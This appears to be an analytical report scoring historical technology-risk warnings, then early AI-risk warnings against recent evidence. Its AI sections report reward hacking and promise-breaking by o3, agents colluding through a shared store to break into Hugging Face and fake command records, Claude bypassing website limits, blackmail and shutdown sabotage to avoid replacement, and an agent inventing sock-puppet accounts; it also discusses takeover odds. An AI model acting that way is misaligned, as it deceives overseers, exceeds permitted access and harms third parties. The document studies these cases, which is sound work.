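| Year | Author and statement | Kind of harm | Basis | Lead time (years) | Verdict |
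|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1670 | Lana de Terzi: airships will bomb cities | Use in war | Mechanism | About 245 | Hit in part |
| 1894 | Chanute: loss of balance will bring aircraft down | Crash | Experience | 16 | Hit |
| 1894 | Chanute: aircraft will make wars rarer | Use in war | Behaviour | 20 | Miss |
| 1895 | Writer in *The Horseless Age*: 30 to 40 mph is unsafe | Crash | Experience | 25 | Hit in part |
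| 1895 | Edison: motor vehicles will be safer than horses | Crash | Analogy | 25 | Miss |
| 1908 | Wilbur Wright: flying will be about as safe as football | Crash | Analogy | 2 | Miss |
| 1922 | Clark: leaded petrol will endanger public health | Slow harm | Mechanism | 57 | Hit |
| 1922 | Midgley: streets will contain too little lead to detect | Slow harm | Guess | 57 | Miss |
| 1933 | Rutherford: atomic energy is "moonshine" | Use in war | Mechanism | 12 | Miss |
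| 1936 | Szilárd: atomic bombs will be thousands of times more powerful | Use in war | Mechanism | 9 | Hit |
| 1937 | Committee of Imperial Defence: bombing will kill 600,000 in sixty days | Use in war | Experience | 3 | False alarm |
| 1940 | Frisch and Peierls: deadly fallout will drift downwind | Slow harm | Mechanism | 14 | Hit in part |
| 1942 | Teller: a bomb might ignite the air | Runaway accident | Mechanism | 3 | False alarm |
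| 1944 | Bohr: an arms race will follow unless nations agree on control | Arms race | Behaviour | 5 | Hit |
| 1945 | Groves: the Soviets need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb | Arms race | Experience | 4 | Miss |
| 1945 | Franck and colleagues: the arms race will probably end in war | Arms race | Behaviour | None yet | Unresolved |
| 1957 | Sakharov: fallout from tests will harm hundreds of thousands | Slow harm | Mechanism | Unknown | Self-defeating |
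| 1967 | Ware: foreign governments may attack companies' networks | Abuse | Behaviour | 42 | Hit in part |
| 1970s | ARPANET's designers: untrustworthy people can be kept off | Abuse | Behaviour | About 15 | Miss |
| 1973 | Metcalfe: strangers will get in by guessing passwords | Abuse | Experience | 15 | Hit |
| 1974 | Berg's committee: altered bacteria might spread disease | Runaway accident | Mechanism | 8 | False alarm |
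| 1975 | Postel: unwanted messages can overwhelm a machine | Abuse | Mechanism | 25 | Hit in part |
| 1984 | Cohen: viruses will spread through networks | Abuse | Experience | 16 | Hit |
| 1994 | Shor: quantum computers could break encryption | Abuse | Mechanism | None yet | Unresolved |
| 1996 | Young and Yung: criminals will lock files and sell the key | Abuse | Mechanism | 17 | Hit |
| 2024 | 38 scientists: mirror bacteria could spread without limit | Runaway accident | Mechanism | None yet | Unresolved |

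The 1937 forecast counts as a false alarm because its death toll was about ten times too high, although the bombing did come.

### Counting the verdicts

| Group | Hits, including partial ones | Fully right | False alarms | Misses | Self-defeating or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Use in war | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Arms race | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Runaway accident | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
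| Slow harm | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Abuse | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **All kinds of harm** | **12** | **7** | **3** | **7** | **4** |
| Mechanism | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Experience | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Analogy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Behaviour | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 15 warnings that can be scored, 12 came true (80%). Practitioners foresaw 12 of 19 harms (63%), but that figure is too high because it leaves out harms that nobody discussed, such as the homelessness caused by the Blitz. The seven misses it counts are all reassurances that proved wrong.

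Counting partial hits as failures cuts the share of warnings that came true to 7 of 15 (47%) and the share of harms foreseen to 7 of 19 (37%). A more generous judge could exclude Teller, who asked a question rather than making a prediction, and Berg's committee, which privately thought the risk was small. Without those two, 12 of 13 warnings came true (92%). Adding Snow's forecast of accidental nuclear explosions and the psychiatric specialists' forecast of mass breakdown to the original 15 makes it 12 of 17 (71%).

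### Mechanisms and attackers

Basing a warning on a known mechanism did not guarantee that it was right. Szilárd, Clark, and Young and Yung each did so and were right. But Teller had a mechanism for burning the atmosphere, and Berg's committee had one for spreading a tumour virus's genes, and neither harm occurred. Rutherford's reassurance also rested on sound physics, and it proved wrong.

Warnings based on a mechanism came true 75% of the time, and those based on experience 80%. Under the stricter rule, the figures are 38% and 60%. The groups are too small to prove that experience is better evidence, but the results don't support the idea that a mechanism is the best evidence.

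A mechanism shows only that a harm is conceivable. Researchers still have to find out whether the process is strong enough to matter, as Teller's colleagues did by calculation and Rowe and Martin did with mice. Some mechanisms do not apply to people. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. Hansen and Tickner report that the mechanism now appears irrelevant to humans, which nobody could have known at the time.

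Warnings of deliberate attack did slightly better than the rest. Of the eight that can be scored, all but the 1937 bombing forecast came true, compared with five of the seven scorable warnings of other kinds. An attacker looks for weaknesses and can keep trying, so a warning about a real weakness is likely to come true eventually. But the gap almost disappears under the stricter rule, which counts four of the eight and three of the seven as having come true.

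These warnings also had an unfair advantage, because most set no deadline and so could hardly be proved wrong. Richard Garwin's warning was easier to test because he gave a yearly rate for nuclear terrorism, and that rate now looks far too high.

### Sizes, dates and reactions

Practitioners were much better at identifying harms than at estimating their size. Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass of uranium by a factor of about 80, while British officials overestimated the death toll from bombing by a factor of ten. Henderson overestimated how much lead people would breathe. Groves expected the first Soviet bomb at least 11 years later than it came. Because the errors went in both directions, routinely doubling or halving experts' figures would not have corrected them.

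Exceptions include Szilárd, who was right about the power of atomic bombs, and the Franck report, which was right about when the Soviets would test one. Programmers also knew the exact date of the year 2000 problem because the code determined it.

Forecasts of how society would respond were often wrong too. Chanute and Orville Wright thought aircraft would lead governments to give up war. Frisch and Peierls thought civilian deaths might stop Britain from using an atomic bomb, and the Franck group doubted that the American public would support its use. Psychiatrists expected Londoners to break down under bombing.

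Some people predicted well how others would respond to the dangers. Henderson said that leaded petrol would be almost everywhere before the public noticed the harm, and Ware said that computer owners would pay only for protection against dangers they could see. Both expected people to carry on as usual until the damage was obvious. The same forecast would have been a bad one for the year 2000 problem, which organisations fixed in time.

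The events that prompt action against a technology can also have little to do with its dangers. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists mad cow disease among the events that turned Europeans against genetically modified crops, although the disease came from feeding meat and bone meal to cattle. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, by contrast, was directly relevant to CFCs, and two years later governments agreed to phase out these chemicals.

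### Harm that grows with the number of users

People who built or promoted a technology tended to judge it by a single machine or a small group of users. Edison compared a motor vehicle with a horse. ARPANET's designers thought about researchers, whose employers could dismiss them. Midgley considered the lead in an average street, not the lead that a whole country's cars would release over decades.

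Edison was eventually right if deaths are counted per vehicle. Morris (2007), in *From Horse Power to Horsepower*, reports that horse-drawn vehicles in Chicago in 1916 killed nearly seven times as many people per vehicle as cars did there in 1997. Historians disagree about how dangerous horses were, though. *miles per oat* (2008) compares two histories of working horses. One says that horse-drawn vehicles caused more accidents per vehicle than motor vehicles later did, and the other disputes the evidence that they were deadly. Morris accepts that cars may do more harm in total than horses did, because there are many more vehicles and people travel much further.

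Some people outside the industry took scale into account. Joseph Aub multiplied the lead in petrol by the number of cars, and Sakharov multiplied tiny doses of radiation by the world's population. But wider use does not always mean more harm. Thousands of laboratories now splice genes, and they have not caused an epidemic.

People can also overestimate harm that grows with use. Morris describes a New Yorker who predicted in the 1890s that horse droppings would reach third-storey windows by 1930. He assumed that the number of horses would keep growing, but cars replaced them.

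### The case that people usually panic

Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old fears of new inventions, is the best-known source for the view that technology usually meets needless panic. Feifer (2018), who hosts its podcast, concluded in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?* that technology's effects are "almost never as bad as predicted". He cites a doctor who reported in 1852 that reading novels had driven someone incurably insane, and another who warned in 1896 that cycling could displace a woman's womb. Philadelphia banned phonographs from a park because they might injure people's ears. Some critics had money at stake. Drivers of horse-drawn cabs, who did more business in the rain, mocked umbrellas as effeminate, and the dairy industry attacked margarine.

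*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) gives a more careful account, mainly about children and the media. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Later researchers asked much the same questions about comics, television, video games and social media.

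In Orben's account, the cycle has four stages. The public becomes alarmed, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they can give useful advice, attention shifts to a newer technology and the cycle begins again.

This account supports the panic view less than it seems to, because people can stop worrying about radio when television arrives without anyone having shown that radio was harmless. Orben also cites the technology scholar David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms become apparent, it is so widespread that controlling it is slow and expensive. Opponents of the panic view make much the same argument.

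Cars don't fit easily with the view that fears of new technology are just panics. In an episode about cars, Feifer recounts a 1904 prediction that "motor maniacs" would soon fill the asylums. He also describes country people who complained about dust, noise and terrifying speeds, and a historian tells him that early drivers ran over chickens, dogs and occasionally children. The complaint about speed was well founded, since cars went on to kill more than a million people a year.

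Supporters of Pessimists Archive fund it with the stated aim of "encouraging and defending technological progress". According to the archive, the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Andrew Ng have both cited it to argue against alarm about AI.

### The case that people usually ignore warnings

In 2001 the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* traced 14 hazards back to their first warnings. Reports of injuries from radiation date from 1896, the first clear warning about asbestos from 1898 and a similar one about CFCs from 1974. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities then did. The editors also invited industry to submit cases of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

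Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap for the second volume. They collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation or false alarms and checked each against later scientific reviews.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
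| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm that led to regulation | 4 |

Of the supposed false alarms, 28 were real risks, even though critics of regulation had supplied most of the list. But the figure of four false alarms depends on a narrow definition, which included a case only if a government had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that the risk was not real. For example, Hansen and Tickner put the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism among the 11 unregulated alarms rather than the false alarms, because no government restricted the vaccine.

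If only the four were false alarms, 28 of the 32 settled warnings were right (88%). If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the share falls to 28 of 43 (65%). The 32 undecided cases could raise or lower the share substantially.

False alarms can also do harm. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. Experts also theorised that major epidemics came every 11 years, and the last three had started in 1946, 1957 and 1968. One adviser proposed making a vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but President Ford decided to vaccinate everyone. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in roughly one person in 100,000 to 200,000. The epidemic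 never came, but Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible given what experts knew at the time.

### Different warners and different harms

| Collection | Who gave the warnings | Main harms | How the cases were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists Archive | Doctors, a composer, a university dean, rival trades | Damage to minds, morals and habits | Old alarms about things people now accept |
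| Orben | Parents, politicians, psychologists | Harm to children from media | Worries that recurred with each new medium |
| European Environment Agency, 2001 | Mainly scientists and doctors | Poisoning, disease, environmental damage | Hazards already known to be real |
| Hansen and Tickner | Scientists, officials, campaigners | Illness and environmental damage | Alarms that critics called needless |

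Both views can be right about the cases they cover. A composer who feared that machines would sing babies to sleep and a doctor who found damaged lungs in asbestos workers were making different kinds of claim, so an error in one is little evidence against the other. The warner's profession is not enough to judge a warning by, since doctors also warned women against novels and bicycles.

Edward Lawless compiled a fairer sample, a list of 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. The sociologist Allan Mazur checked them a generation later and judged 18 of the warnings (58%) valid, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often true than those from an official or a campaign group. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was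 true.

Mazur's 58% is probably a better guide to health warnings than the 80% in the table of practitioners, because Mazur used cases that Lawless had chosen for being controversial rather than for having come true. It is less useful for judging warnings about war or crime, which Lawless did not set out to cover.

### Five technologies are not 26 cases

The 15 scored warnings had a success rate of 80%. Even if they were a random sample, that would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. They are neither random nor independent. Eight of the 26 statements concern nuclear weapons and seven concern computer networks, and many of the people who made the statements worked together or read one another's work. Leaving out the warnings about networks would lower the success rate to 70%.

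This report covers these five technologies because they became important, which tends to favour the people who warned about them. The table would leave out an engineer who predicted that criminals would misuse a device that never sold. It also omits technologies that people abandoned because of a warning, so it may undercount self-defeating warnings.

The table says least about the largest harms. Teller's burning atmosphere is the only settled warning of a disaster that could have killed everyone.

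## Early warnings about AI and what has happened since

Some of the people who created the computer warned that machines might one day take control from humans, a disaster on the scale of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere. Nobody can judge yet whether that warning was accurate. But they and later writers also predicted smaller harms, and enough evidence has appeared since 2025 to check several of those predictions.

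### The warnings, 1951 to 2016

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory behind the modern computer, said in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a radio talk that year, he said that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

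Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, gave a more specific warning in *Science* in May 1960. He wrote that if a machine acts too fast for people to stop it, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". One of his examples was a draughts program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which had learned to beat him. In a reply published that September, Samuel argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". But he allowed that it might have "subsidiary intentions" that followed from its programmer's intentions.

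I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, wrote in 1965 that if a machine were more intelligent than any human, it could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

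In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained how a machine with a harmless goal could develop harmful sub-goals without anyone programming them in. A chess robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people switching it off. It would win more games with more computing power, so it also has a reason to acquire some, if necessary by breaking into other machines.

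The philosopher Nick Bostrom added a warning about deception in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that an AI with the wrong goal has a reason to behave well while it is weak and to act on that goal only once nobody can stop it. He called this a "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a system is safe.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four other researchers published in 2016, was about more ordinary accidents. One was reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in training or testing without doing what the score was meant to measure. A cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess might turn off its camera. Another was unsafe exploration, in which a system does damage while trying things out, for example by pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket. There was more evidence for these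 warnings than for the earlier ones, because programs that learned to play games had already found loopholes in their scoring.

### Reward hacking

Developers now train AI models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. On programming tasks the grader often just runs tests, so a model can pass by changing the tests instead of fixing the program.

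In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. On a larger set of mostly simpler tasks, it had cheated in less than 1% of attempts. METR suggested that the difference was partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

A model that cheats may have learned a few tricks or a general habit of working for the score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tried to distinguish the two by changing what a model believed about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changed to match.

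They did this by training two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The conflict was necessary because a helpful model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too. The measure was:

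gap = share using a style when the grader prefers it − share using it when the grader opposes it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of o3 saved during one training run. The gap between the grader and everyone else, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew as training went on. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, hardly changed.

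They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

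In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership and the grader as having opposite preferences. The late version's honesty depended on its belief about the grader, so it broke its promise least when it believed that its developers cared more about finishing the task.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so they differed from the model the public used. The evidence of a rise comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and results were mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. But Højmark and colleagues also found a much larger gap in a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that rewarded cheating. On one set of coding tasks, that model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

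Reward hacking can also lead to worse behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a study that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in November 2025. An experimental model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. Anthropic found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of these other behaviours, though the model still cheated. They apparently came less from the cheating itself than from the model learning that it was a system that breaks rules.

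### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, reward hacking did serious harm outside the company that trained the models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each AI agent, a model that can run commands by itself, gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used that way.

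METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

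Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their records and reject any flag they had not captured properly, so hundreds of them began looking for a way to fool it. On 10 July one agent found working passwords for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and over the next two days about 700 agents took part in breaking into its systems.

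OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal solutions, according to The Decoder. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many had already judged their tasks impossible, so a stolen solution would not have helped. OpenAI had not set up the check the agents were trying to evade, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and too many records to read, so they relied on the company's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The numbers are probably sound, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that sent them, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

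The break-in was more likely because the test set impossible tasks and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. But the 2016 warning covers this case, since it was about what capable systems do when the measure is faulty. The agents also had instructions to use only the intended flaw.

The same episode included unsafe exploration. Some agents crashed their own runs while trying new tricks, and on 4 July, before the main attack, heavy use of the software store caused an outage. The 2016 paper mostly dealt with systems that do damage because they do not know what an action will lead to, but many of these agents knew their experiments were risky and went ahead anyway.

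### Unintended actions on real websites

Most other incidents have been much smaller. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. The model used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

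Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world effect. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These cases fit Wiener's warning well, because in most of them Claude pursued its assigned task but by means that nobody wanted.

More serious cases had emerged in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet.

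### Where the predicted behaviour did not appear

After those incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models at work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about. Serious break-ins therefore seem to be very rare, though most of the records came from work that offered no opportunity for one. The search was also not an independent test, because Anthropic used its own model to check its own models.

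Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also found no case in recent internal tests of a model breaking out of a properly built sandbox, a closed environment that isolates a model from other systems. Models did exploit mistakes people had made in setting up sandboxes.

The evidence for Omohundro's prediction that AI systems would protect themselves is weaker still, because most of it comes from invented situations. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in a fictional company and gave them access to emails showing that someone planned to replace them. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 turned to blackmail and similar misconduct up to 96% of the time. The scenario left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a model would do this in an ordinary office.

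In a version where Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The models therefore don't seem to have been just playing along with an obvious test. If anything, suspecting a test made them blackmail less often.

Another well-known result depended more on how the instructions were worded. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research had models solve a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even when instructed to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that models were confused about whether to finish the problems first. When they made clear that shutdown took priority, the sabotage disappeared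 in every model they tested, including o3. Palisade later found that a few models still resisted under clearer instructions, so confusion explains much but not all of the behaviour.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made a broader criticism that year. They compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes, used too few controls and read human motives into what they saw. This criticism applies more to the blackmail tests than to the study of o3's training, which avoided much of it by comparing matched copies of a model and including pairs of preferences unrelated to the grader.

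Anthropic has since offered an explanation of the blackmail that Omohundro did not consider. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. It says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If this explanation is right, novels, films and perhaps the early warnings themselves helped to cause what the warnings predicted. Omohundro would then have correctly predicted the behaviour in these tests but been wrong about its cause.

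AI systems still misbehaved in other ways after the blackmail was fixed. A later post by Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf.

The Hugging Face agents are the best real evidence for Omohundro's predictions, though they don't fit them completely. They broke into other machines and gathered passwords and computing power, as he had predicted, although their goal was only a good score. Some also agreed to experiments that would end their own runs so that other agents could learn about the scorer. In one message, a volunteer was asked to accept "permadeath". Many of the volunteers had little time left or thought they had already failed, so they had little to gain by surviving. Omohundro expected agents to protect themselves only where doing so serves a goal, so his theory can explain why they volunteered,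 but he did not predict that agents would adopt one another's goals.

### Machines that understand what people mean

Many early examples involve a machine that takes an order too literally. Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into grins. Today's chatbots would not make that mistake, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing and usually grasp what someone wants from a badly worded request. None of the early writers gave much attention to the possibility that a machine could learn to do this.

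Some people conclude that the older arguments were wrong. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge ordinary moral questions about as well as most people, and that MIRI's researchers had expected this to be much harder. Developers could use such a model to judge the actions of other systems, instead of writing human values down as a formula. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that he had always expected a highly intelligent machine to understand people but not care.

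Bostrom's book supports that reply. He wrote that the AI might well realise its programmers had meant something else, but that its goal would still be the one they had given it. The argument therefore depends on whether a system that understands an instruction also acts on it.

AI systems usually do what their users want, or more than a billion people would not use them. But when they don't, it isn't because they misunderstood. When METR asked o3 in 2025 whether one of its cheats was what the user had wanted, it answered no all ten times. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway. Højmark and colleagues describe a late version of o3 that recalled what OpenAI's leadership wanted and then did what it thought the grader would reward.

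Barnett is right that the prediction of a literal-minded machine was a poor one, and that a model which understands human values is a useful tool. But his argument does not refute Wiener, Omohundro or the main part of Bostrom's case, because those arguments are about what a machine would pursue rather than what it would understand.

The early writers also missed that AI systems would reason in language people can read. METR could investigate the agents' motives only because the agents had written out their reasoning. Some agents learned to fake the record of their commands, but they made little attempt to disguise their reasoning, which made them easier to catch than Bostrom's deceptive AI would have been.

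Most of the early writers also pictured a single machine. Turing came closest to predicting the message board, because he imagined machines sharpening their wits by talking to each other.

### Verdicts

| Year | Author and statement | Basis | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing: machines will take control | Argument about what machines could become | Unresolved |
| 1960 | Wiener: machines may pursue a purpose we did not quite intend | Early game programs and analogy | Hit in part |
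| 1960 | Samuel: nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in | How programs of the time worked | Miss |
| 1965 | Good: a machine cleverer than people will set off an intelligence explosion, probably before 2000 | Mechanism | Unresolved, with the date wrong |
| 2008 | Omohundro: AI systems will protect themselves and seize resources | Mechanism | Hit in part |
| 2014 | Bostrom: an AI will behave well until it is strong enough to take over | Mechanism | Unresolved |
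| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues: systems will exploit faults in their reward | Experience | Hit |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues: systems will do damage while exploring | Experience and mechanism | Hit in part |

Wiener's warning is a partial hit because he had disasters such as nuclear war in mind, and nothing on that scale has happened. Samuel reassured readers that machines would do what their programmers specified, but OpenAI had specified nothing like an attack on another company. This counts against his reassurance even if, as he could object, people did put the reward into the machine and cheating follows from it as a subsidiary intention.

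One condition for Bostrom's treacherous turn now exists. Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Højmark and colleagues also saw this in GPT-5.5. When they simply told the model in its instructions that the grader and the users wanted different things, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the users. But a model can behave better under observation without waiting for a chance to seize power.

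All four warnings that can be scored came true at least in part, but only one was fully right. Like other collections of famous warnings, this sample makes early warnings look more accurate than they were. In 1950 Wiener also predicted that automatic factories would cause unemployment that made the Depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". American unemployment has not come near its 1930s level since. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Counting these two as false alarms would cut the success rate to four in six.

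### How likely is a takeover?

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave three lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the American military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

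In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk over the coming year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He gave two main reasons. He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year on the current path. He also thinks no single existing method has better than even odds of keeping it under control. Multiplying a third by a half gives about 17%, which is consistent with his answer.

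He also doubts that companies could slow down safely, because someone might steal their most powerful systems while they waited. He has said that laboratories should stop work on better algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Part of his evidence is recent misbehaviour. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes an example from his lectures. During a test by the AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent invented another user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email. This shows that an agent will deceive people to complete a task, but it is much weaker evidence that agents could defeat a government.

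Sceptics give far lower figures. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, most of them forecasters with strong records, and had them argue for eight weeks. At the end, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant at 20%. Neither figure is directly comparable with Christiano's, which is for an AI takeover that people might survive.

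The sceptics expected slower progress. They thought machines would struggle to act in the physical world and people would respond to problems as they arose. They worried more about the distant future, and put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years at about 30%.

Their view of how people would respond has some support. Hugging Face locked the agents out within days, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. Their view of progress has proved much less accurate. In the same institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, forecasters with outstanding records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. A forecaster who thought in 2023 that superintelligence was many decades away has good reason to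 revise that estimate, but could still think that people would keep control of it.

Christiano's forecast has a near deadline, but one year without an AI takeover would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose someone is undecided between his 10% estimate for the next year and a sceptic's estimate of practically zero. If the year passes without a takeover, that person should favour the sceptic by only 53 to 47. If development ran at full speed until November 2029 without a takeover, the evidence against the 50% estimate would be stronger, and the same person should favour the sceptic by two to one.

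## What the record implies for alignment work done in advance

Someone who shares Christiano's fear of an AI takeover still has to decide whether work done now would help prevent one, because early work can be useless even when the worry behind it is right. Early work can also be useful when the worry is wrong.

| Early action | Was the worry right? | Did acting early help? |
|---|---|---|
| The Wrights' work on control, from 1899 | Yes | Yes, powered flight depended on it |
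| Leaded petrol hearings, 1925 | Yes | Hardly, sales soon resumed |
| Szilárd's secret patent, 1936 | Yes | Hardly |
| British preparations for bombing, 1937–39 | In kind, but far too high | Yes, people left the cities or used shelters |
| Network security reports, 1967–72 | Yes | Little, because most designers ignored them |
| Recombinant DNA rules, 1976 | No, for the experiments they covered | They taught laboratory safety but slowed cancer research |
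| Quantum-resistant encryption, from 2016 | Unresolved | Yes, against weaknesses that AI found |

In four of these seven cases the worry was simply right, but early action clearly helped in only one of the four. The value of starting early depends on more than the accuracy of the warning:

gain from starting now = chance of the harm × (share prevented by starting now − share prevented by starting later) × size of the harm

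Starting now gains nothing if a later start would prevent just as much harm, however likely the harm is. Most arguments about when to work on alignment are about how much more harm an early start would prevent.

### AI Impacts' survey of early action

In 2020 AI Impacts looked for past efforts that resembled work on AI safety. Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. The scores measure how closely a case resembles AI safety work, not whether the effort succeeded.

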